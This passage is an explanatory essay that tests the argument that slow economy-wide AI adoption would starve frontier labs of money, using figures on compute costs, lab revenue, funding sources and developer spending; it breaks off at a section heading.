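# Financing frontier AI training without broad adoption revenue

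## What is the argument that slow adoption would starve AI of money?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or divisions of companies that train the most capable AI models. To train a model, a lab runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and each generation of models has needed far more of this processing power, or compute, than the last. Customers cover part of the cost, and shareholders, lenders and parent companies cover the rest, mostly because they expect customers to pay much more later.

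How soon those customers appear depends on diffusion (also called adoption here), the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. This position is called the normal-technology view, after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

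The argument is that if AI spreads slowly, revenue from customers will also arrive slowly, and labs will be unable to keep buying the compute that makes models more capable. Slow adoption would then hold back the technology itself as well as its effects. If this is right, capabilities could not advance quickly while the economy adopts them at its usual pace.

### How a lab spends and receives money

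A lab uses compute for two broad purposes, inference and research. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Its cost rises with use, and customers' fees can cover it. Research compute goes to experiments and training new models, and the lab pays for it before anyone can buy the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, research and development takes the bulk of AI companies' compute spending, so most of that spending is for models that are not yet on sale.

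Labs rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (here Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). A hyperscaler's spending on long-lived assets, such as chips and data centres, is called capital expenditure, or capex. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before paying for new investment, and free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. A company that generates $100 billion and invests $90 billion has $10 billion of free cash flow left to pay dividends or repay debt. If it invests $120 billion, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to cover the shortfall with savings or outside funding.

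A lab that rents compute pays for it each month out of operating cash flow, so it can report modest capex even when it has promised enormous sums to its suppliers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for a stock-market listing, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

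### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Capability growth needs fast-growing compute.
2. Fast-growing compute needs fast-growing money.
3. Money on that scale lasts only if revenue comes to support it.
4. Revenue on that scale needs broad adoption.
5. Adoption is slow.

If all of these hold, labs run short of money for compute and capability growth slows.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which compounds to 125-fold in three years. Cheaper chips offset some of the cost. If a dollar bought 40% more compute each year, to pick an illustrative figure, fivefold growth in compute would still require a budget that grows about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Very few large businesses have ever grown that fast for long.

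The later premises are looser. Investors can fund losses for years, so the argument depends heavily on what "lasts" means. It also depends heavily on what "broad" means, because revenue comes from whoever pays, and adoption is very uneven. According to the same review, software developers took up AI coding assistants widely within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training, but a lab can sell to programmers in the meantime.

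The argument also depends on what "slow" means. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite survey evidence that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If the share of work hours rose from 1% to 4% over two years, nearly all work would still be done without AI, so adoption would be slow. But revenue would have quadrupled if it grew in proportion to hours. Revenue can therefore grow fast while adoption is slow, as long as the starting level is low. The argument requires a claim about how fast spending and revenue each grow, and slow adoption alone doesn't establish one.

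### Where the money can come from

Every dollar that a lab spends has a source:

> spending = revenue + new equity + new debt + subsidy from a parent company or a state

New equity is money from selling new shares. Anthropic's planned listing, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is an example, but Anthropic receives money only from the shares it sells itself, not from those that existing holders are selling. New debt is borrowing. A subsidy is money that a government supplies, or that a parent such as Alphabet moves into its lab from a profitable business. Strictly, the identity also needs a term for cash that the lab raised in earlier years and spends now. This term can be large, since by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. A shortage of new funding would affect a lab in that position only after a delay.

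A made-up example shows the force of the argument. A lab spends $20 billion a year and earns $10 billion, so it needs $10 billion from outside investors. Each year, its spending triples and its revenue doubles. The gap grows to $40 billion after one year (60 minus 20) and $140 billion after two (180 minus 40). Although revenue has quadrupled, the lab needs fourteen times as much outside money as when it started. If revenue tripled each year and spending doubled instead, revenue would cover the lab's spending within two years.

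Each source of money puts pressure on a particular premise:

| Source of money | Term in the identity | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to a narrow group of heavy users | Revenue | Revenue needs broad adoption (4) |
| Profits of large technology companies | Subsidy from a parent; new equity if the company buys shares in an outside lab | Lasting money needs revenue (3), since the profits come from other products |
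| Shareholders | New equity | Lasting money needs revenue (3), for as long as they believe in later revenue |
| Circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products | Usually new equity | Lasting money needs revenue (3), for as long as the supplier can afford it |
| Lenders | New debt | Lasting money needs revenue (3), until repayments fall due |
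| States and their investment funds | Subsidy, new equity, or revenue if the state is a customer | Lasting money needs revenue (3); as a large customer, a state also attacks the need for broad adoption (4) |

Shareholders and lenders provide money in exchange for a claim on future income, so their funding mostly postpones the need for AI revenue to cover the bill. A parent company or a state can have other reasons to pay, such as protecting an existing business or gaining a military advantage, and may never require AI to earn the money back. None of these funding sources affects the first two premises, which would weaken if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability or if chip prices fell much faster than they have.

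### What Narayanan and Kapoor actually claim

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outside world puts a "speed limit" on AI development, mainly by limiting how fast developers can learn. That phrase makes it easy to attribute the argument about money to them. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on them), adoption (the decision to use those products) and diffusion (the wider changes that make use worthwhile), and places speed limits at each stage. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary by Steve Newman that both men reviewed in draft, explains how the later stages feed back into the earlier ones. Developers learn how a system fails in real workplaces only after it is used there, so each round of improvement has to wait for the previous round to spread.

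Newman illustrates this with AlphaZero and Waymo. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. The development behind Waymo's self-driving cars has taken twenty years because every stage needed painstaking trials on real roads. More money would have bought Waymo more cars, but a company can responsibly put only so many on the road before the previous version has proved safe.

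Narayanan's slides summarize the idea as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." They list factors that slow each stage, including researchers herding around popular ideas, the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, users' learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms, but they do not list capital.

The two mechanisms can operate separately. A lab that gives its product away learns from millions of users but earns nothing from them, so the financing argument would constrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit would constrain a lab that had unlimited money but no users to learn from.

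Their later writing is even harder to reconcile with the idea that slow adoption would starve AI of money. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in 2025, they predict slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because effects on society would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly", with human and organisational change setting the pace of transformation. The five premises rule out that future. The financing argument is therefore an addition to the normal-technology view, and a reader could reject it and keep the rest of the view.

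Narayanan and Kapoor do expect a limit on one kind of capability, "strong AGI". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement they wrote with their best-known opponents in Asterisk, defines this as AI that can do virtually everything that top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They think that no lab will produce it by scaling up models behind closed doors, and that building it will take a feedback loop with the real world. Here too, their reason is that the models would lack experience. Both sides expect rapid progress on the things that labs can measure, and they agree that AI systems will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

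### Cotra and Narayanan on the minimum

Investors come up in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worries that labs will use AI mainly to speed up AI research. She says they would "make enough money to keep going" but would not bother to build, for example, a really good personal assistant, because that is hard now and would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities. Narayanan calls the concern fair but the outcome unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

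Later Narayanan asks why Cotra expects AI's uneven abilities to even out. She answers that the large companies see a truly general system as the grand prize, which is why they put so little effort into products, "just enough to keep investors excited for the next round". Narayanan agrees with this reading of their strategy and adds that he has seen some executives state it explicitly. But he thinks the labs have had to put in "much more effort into product development than they'd hoped", perhaps reluctantly. Cotra accepts this, and says that in 2015 OpenAI's founders probably imagined something closer to the invention of the nuclear bomb, with one big insight to develop and scale up.

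In terms of the identity, Cotra describes a lab that funds itself with new equity and uses its products to advertise the next share sale. Narayanan replies that these products have turned out to take a lot of resources. He doesn't say what forced labs to commit those resources. It could have been investors who wanted to see sales, competitors, or the discovery that models were less useful out of the box than everyone had assumed. Nor does he say that money is running short. At most, the exchange supports the claim that staff and compute that might have gone into research go into products instead. This diversion slows a lab somewhat, but it may also bring in revenue that pays for more research, so it is much less serious than being starved of money.

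Both views have found some support since. The AI as Normal Technology guide cites GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, as a sign of the shift to products, because its main advance was choosing automatically between faster and slower modes for ordinary users. OpenAI was also sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Cotra's view gets support from Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, which is that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. On that reading, Anthropic is openly asking prospective shareholders to fund this plan, not hiding it behind its products.

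### A warning with a condition attached

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the financing argument explicitly in a discussion of bottlenecks. A frontier training run cost about $500 million in compute alone when it was published in February 2026, and the report cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Consumer trust in AI was still low on average and many enterprises were struggling to adopt it successfully, so the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment were uncertain. If that investment doesn't produce revenue, companies may sharply cut spending on scale. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

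This covers nearly all the premises of the argument, with two differences. First, the review's claim is conditional, and it doesn't estimate how likely the revenue is to fail to appear. Second, the review includes another source of progress, estimating that algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. The revenue also looks less likely to fail to appear than it did in February. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, although that revenue has to be weighed against the commitments it must support.

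Funding also plays a part in the review's scenarios for 2030, which come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In "Progress stalls", a significant drop in AI investment is one possible cause, along with diminishing returns from larger training runs and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. In "Progress slows", developers struggle with technical problems such as getting models to keep learning after training, and scaling slows as investors see lower returns. Here the technology disappoints first and investors react, which partly reverses the order in the starvation argument, which requires funding to dry up while the technology is still improving. If funding and progress later fall together, it will be hard to tell which of these happened.

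### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The strongest published opposition to the normal-technology view comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI that automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. (Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this sort of evidence. Their guide points to a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.)

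On this account, the adopters who matter most are the labs themselves, the government and the military. Labs face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so little stops them from using each new model to build the next. Hospitals could take thirty years to catch up without affecting that process.

This is a serious reply to the claim that diffusion limits AI's importance, but it does not address finance. A lab that uses its own model to write code earns no money from doing so, and the work takes up compute. Government and military users do pay, but the only sum the paper mentions is $800 million of Defense Department contracts, spread across OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. That is less than the low end of the projected cost of one next-generation training run. The paper also notes that users' willingness to pay for AI is growing historically fast. This is relevant to revenue,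 but the paper uses it to measure how much AI matters to people, not to make an argument about funding.

Their position does suggest an answer, though they don't state it. If AI takes over AI research, each dollar of research compute may buy more progress, which would weaken the premise that capability growth needs ever more compute. The money would also need to last only until then. In the joint statement for Asterisk, three of the AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so on their view investors would have to fund the labs for roughly a decade or less, not the several decades that full diffusion might take. Those years would still be very expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold annually until 2030, they would use about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest runs behind today's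 models.

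## What does frontier AI development cost, and how fast is the bill growing?

Published figures for the cost of frontier AI run from half a billion dollars to a trillion, mostly because they measure four different things:

- the final training run, which produces the model that a lab releases
- research compute as a whole, including that run
- inference for customers
- the capex of the whole industry, which builds data centres for many companies besides the frontier labs

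Adding a lab's compute bill to the industry's capex would count some money twice, because the lab's rent helps a cloud company recover what it already spent on chips and buildings.

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Labs have published little about their spending, with the major exception of Anthropic's stock-market filing, so many of the estimates start from press reports.

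### The final training run

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on national AI capability, that frontier costs are growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, citing a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues. At those rates, the cost of a frontier training run would rise from the $500 million given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to between $1 billion and $1.75 billion in one year, and to between $2 billion and about $6 billion in two.

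That growth rate is uncertain, though. The trade publication SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the training cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $150 million. Going from $150 million to $500 million in three years requires growth of only about 50% a year. The two estimates may not cover the same work. According to the safety report, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which one estimate could easily include and the other omit.

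The final training run is a small part of what it costs to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, taken from press reports, with its own estimates of the cloud cost of the final run for each model OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The estimates leave out the trial runs that prepare for a final one. Epoch AI concluded that most of the research compute went to research and experiments rather than final runs. Someone who raised $500 million could pay for one final run, but not for the many experiments needed to determine which run is worth doing.

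### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarterly figure is close to $40 billion annualised, or about 92 times the 2023 level. Costs therefore grew slightly more than fourfold a year over a little more than three years. Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

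Anthropic's spending has recently grown faster than its trend. The third quarter alone cost more than the first two combined, based on the first-half total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Some of this increase reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of third-quarter compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic says this compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Prices were already rising in the spring, when *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the hourly price of AI chips about 30% higher than at the start of the year. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data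 centres and part of another, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. At these higher prices, a sixfold increase in spending buys less than six times as much compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online, so its compute could later grow faster than its spending.

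Information about OpenAI's spending comes mainly from its plans and press reports rather than its accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cites reports that the company's 2025 cloud bill would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 level. Later reports put it at $16 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

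OpenAI has also disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which provides a check that doesn't depend on leaked accounts. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI converts this capacity into computing power, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and finds that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its spending and electrical capacity tripled. Each dollar therefore bought about a third more computing power every year, close to Epoch's figure of 30% annual improvement for AI chips in general.

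### How much of the bill is research?

In 2025, the share was roughly half at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) bases its OpenAI estimate on reported figures and adds that research took a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total bill tripled between those years while the inference share rose, so inference spending must have more than tripled and research spending less than tripled.

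Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, but calls the figure "somewhat speculative". It starts from a report in The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute. The same report put revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The $6.8 billion total is 42.5% of OpenAI's $16 billion, which fits with separate reports that Anthropic's compute bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's that year.

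Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, so research took 79% of the total. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of the year, or 95% on research. A lab with few customers still has to pay for experiments, and the research share falls as usage grows. The safety report says research takes the bulk of AI companies' compute spending, which fits these two labs better than it fits OpenAI.

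If Anthropic still devotes 50–60% of its compute to research, its research bill is now $20 billion to $24 billion a year. The figure could well be lower, because its sales have grown enormously since 2025 and serving customers takes compute. But labs now also use their own models as research assistants, and that inference adds to research costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

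Growth in customers' use is harder to measure in dollars. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the world's capacity to produce tokens (the word fragments that AI systems read and write) grows three- to fourfold a year. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year. That gap would help explain why short-term compute has become so expensive.

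### What a gigawatt costs

The companies that own data centres have to pay for them long before a lab uses them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of building, equipping and operating the site. Memory makes up 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

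A funding squeeze would stop new construction quickly, but a finished data centre is cheap to keep running, at least for an owner without large debts to repay. The squeeze would therefore tend to stop the growth of compute long before it reduced the amount in use.

Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach $1 trillion on an annualised basis in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers' part of that spending had been growing at about 70% a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes to data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems, rather than to buying chips that work today.

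Capex is by far the largest of the four costs, but it is growing more slowly than the leading labs' compute bills. These labs have been taking a growing share of what the industry builds.

### Why most AI compute goes elsewhere

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s. Installation takes time, so perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, or 12 million if the delay is two quarters instead of one. Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs with the most compute are:

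| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's operating compute assuming the shorter delay and 51% assuming the longer one. The Google and Meta figures are the least certain because nobody outside those companies knows exactly how they divide their chips.

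Much of the rest goes to work that has little to do with frontier models. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. Third parties estimated that Meta used about half its AI compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other likely users are smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and people building systems for images, biology or robotics.

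Part of the industry's capex pays for advertising systems and ordinary cloud services that would have customers even if frontier models stopped improving, so total capex is not the same as the cost of frontier development.

The leading labs have had room to grow faster than the industry. Juniewicz and You find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In such a market, a lab can quadruple its compute each year only by taking a bigger share. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry, and keeping up fourfold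 growth would require capex to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### A yardstick bill

It helps to have one concrete bill against which to measure each source of money. Anthropic's annualised $40 billion is a convenient starting point, with its fourfold trend as the fast case and twofold growth as a slower one:

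| Growth per year | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | $40 billion | $160 billion | $640 billion |
| Twofold | $40 billion | $80 billion | $160 billion |

These are extrapolations, not forecasts. The fourfold rate comes from a company that started from a very small base, and the $40 billion includes a lot of compute at unusually high short-term prices.

The fast case looks doubtful because of the computing capacity it would require. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 on an average capacity of around 1.25 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. At that price, $640 billion would rent about 50 gigawatts, compared with 3 gigawatts for $40 billion. Building the additional 47 gigawatts at $38 billion each would cost about $1.8 trillion over two years, so one lab would absorb close to the whole industry's current AI capex. The twofold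 case needs about 9 more gigawatts, or some $360 billion of construction over two years, which is huge but within what the industry already spends. These estimates are crude because both prices will change, but the difference between the two cases is too large for that to matter much.

Anthropic's contracts also suggest growth slower than fourfold a year. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. A $40 billion annual bill that grew by about half each year would add up to $448 billion by then. If the bill doubled each year, cumulative spending would reach that total in about three years, and if it quadrupled, in about two. However, the contracts set a minimum, and Anthropic keeps signing more.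 Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of the filing a week apart.

OpenAI's internal forecast falls between the two cases. The company expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold a year before then.

### What would it cost to fund training alone?

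A funder, such as a government or a very rich company, that wanted AI capabilities to keep advancing whether or not anyone used the results would not have to pay for customer inference, advertising systems or ordinary cloud computing. If the five labs used 38% of the world's operating compute and devoted half of that to research, frontier research took about a fifth of the total. The one-half is a guess for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. A fifth of $1 trillion in annual capex is about $200 billion.

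The funder could save much more by backing a single lab, since five labs presumably repeat many of each other's experiments. OpenAI's research used about a twentieth of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Several companies and many governments could afford half of its planned $50 billion bill for 2026, or $25 billion, for a year.

But the savings don't last if research costs keep growing at close to the recent rate. If costs quadruple each year, a bill cut in half returns to its original size in six months. A bill cut to a twentieth takes a little over two years to return, or just over four if costs only double each year. In the yardstick, a lab that spends half its compute on research has a research bill of $20 billion now, which would reach $80 billion in two years if costs double annually and $320 billion if they quadruple. The starvation argument is therefore right that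 frontier training needs fast-growing funding, but the sums start from a much lower base than the headline capex. The first place to look for that funding is the customers whose inference the funder was ignoring, because what they pay above the cost of serving them can go to research.

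## How much can AI labs earn while most of the economy has barely adopted AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion annualised. Anthropic accounted for $68 billion of that annualised total, well above its compute bill of nearly $40 billion. The fourth premise of the starvation argument is that labs need broad adoption to earn revenue on the necessary scale. That already looks wrong for one lab at its present size, but it could still be right for the much larger bills that several more years of growth would bring.

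### Revenue since 2023

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), which relies on a ChatGPT analysis of the company's filing. The same analysis gives $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, which matches press coverage of the filing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

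OpenAI has not published full accounts, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had been $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Growth then slowed before picking up again. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* says revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $6.7 billion in the second.

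| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion annualised | $41 million for the year |
| 2024 | $6 billion annualised | $386 million for the year |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion annualised | About $9 billion annualised |
| Early 2026 | Over $25 billion annualised (February) | Over $47 billion annualised (May) |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion annualised | No figure published |

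Annualised figures need care when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with an annualised rate about twice what it had earned that year, and a customer who paid in December does not have to pay again in January. Still, Anthropic's figures have held up. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, written before the filing became public, converted an annualised $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month and warned that the company might not sustain it. Anthropic then averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter.

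OpenAI's figures have been shakier. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. The figure was also about $50 billion in early November, so revenue seems to have been flat for at least a few weeks.

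### Who pays

A small number of companies pay for most of Anthropic's revenue. The technology research firm Sacra finds that about 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of total revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%, or about $230 each, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

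Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that five customers supplied roughly $8 billion, or about a quarter, of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026.

Coding's share of this revenue is harder to estimate because neither lab publishes a full breakdown. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was at most a little over a quarter of Anthropic's total, which was at least $9 billion by then. But many programmers use Anthropic's models through other companies' tools. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that two of those tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The two shares can't simply be added because they come from different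 dates, but together they make it likely that coding was the largest single use.

OpenAI began with consumers and has been moving towards businesses. Blake reports that businesses supplied more than half of its revenue in the third quarter, sooner than OpenAI had projected, partly because of coding agents. Business revenue doubled in that quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If it rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion while total revenue rose by $3.3 billion, businesses supplied about three-quarters of the growth. PitchBook (2026) put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80% in June. Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it earns nothing from people who use its models but won't pay.

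Other technology firms also sell Anthropic's models. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, so Anthropic depends on companies that compete with it. The final buyers on these marketplaces can be any kind of business, so this revenue doesn't show that the models' users are technology firms.

Marketplace sales also make the two labs' revenues hard to compare. According to Futurum Group, when a customer buys $1 of AI use through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its own cut of about 20 cents, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar. If marketplaces handled half of Anthropic's sales, and Anthropic counted only 20 cents of each dollar sold there, its $68 billion would shrink to about $41 billion, roughly level with OpenAI. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since Anthropic's actual cut may be much larger. It wouldn't affect Anthropic's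 profit, because Anthropic has to count the partner's share as a cost when it counts the whole dollar.

### How little of the economy this is

Official surveys show business adoption growing much more slowly. The US Census Bureau found that under 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and around 9% did by mid-2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. These shares are probably higher now, because the surveys came before most of the revenue in the table.

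In surveys, the share of European firms using AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled and Anthropic's yearly revenue grew twelvefold. New adopters can't account for much of that growth, so most of it must have come from existing users spending more or from customers switching suppliers.

Surveys of this kind barely measure spending. A firm where one employee uses a chatbot counts the same as a firm that runs coding agents all day, even if the second pays a thousand times as much. The survey evidence Narayanan cites on intensity, which put generative AI at 0.5–3.5% of US work hours, is more relevant to revenue. But it can miss spending on agents, because an agent that works overnight uses a lot of compute and almost none of anyone's working hours.

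An AI lab's paying base can be narrow. Anthropic has 11,900 large customers, and even if all of them were American, they would be 0.2% of the roughly six million US firms with employees.

### What software developers alone could pay

Suppose the labs had to earn $100 billion a year from software development alone. The research firm SlashData counted about 47 million developers worldwide in early 2025, including students and hobbyists, and other estimates are lower. For this purpose, 30 million professionals is a reasonable round figure.

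| Developers who pay (or whose employers do) | Yearly spend each to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|
| 30 million | $3,333 |
| 10 million | $10,000 |
| 5 million | $20,000 |
| 1 million | $100,000 |

The middle rows look achievable. If a developer costs an employer $150,000 a year, spending $10,000 on AI tools pays for itself once they make the developer more than about 7% more productive. The same spending is harder to justify where developers earn $20,000. At $100,000 per developer, the tools would have to do most of a developer's job or take on work that nobody was doing. At $10,000 each, a third of the world's professional developers could support about as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic now earn from everything.

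But that sum will have to cover much larger bills. Compute and infrastructure took about 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If that share stayed the same and the yardstick bill doubled every year, reaching $160 billion in two years, the lab would need about $276 billion in revenue. Spread over the world's 30 million professional developers, that is $9,200 each for a single lab. If the bill quadrupled every year instead, reaching $640 billion, the lab would need $1.1 trillion, or nearly $37,000 per developer.

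Coding revenue could support a lab through another year or so of doubling. After that, labs would have to sell AI across other kinds of work, such as law, finance, customer service or scientific research. A few heavy users in each field might be enough, which is far short of the economy-wide change that the normal-technology view expects to take decades. In the fast case, I don't think narrow use would be enough, because $1.1 trillion is about 1% of world output.

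### How a lab can profit on each customer and still lose money

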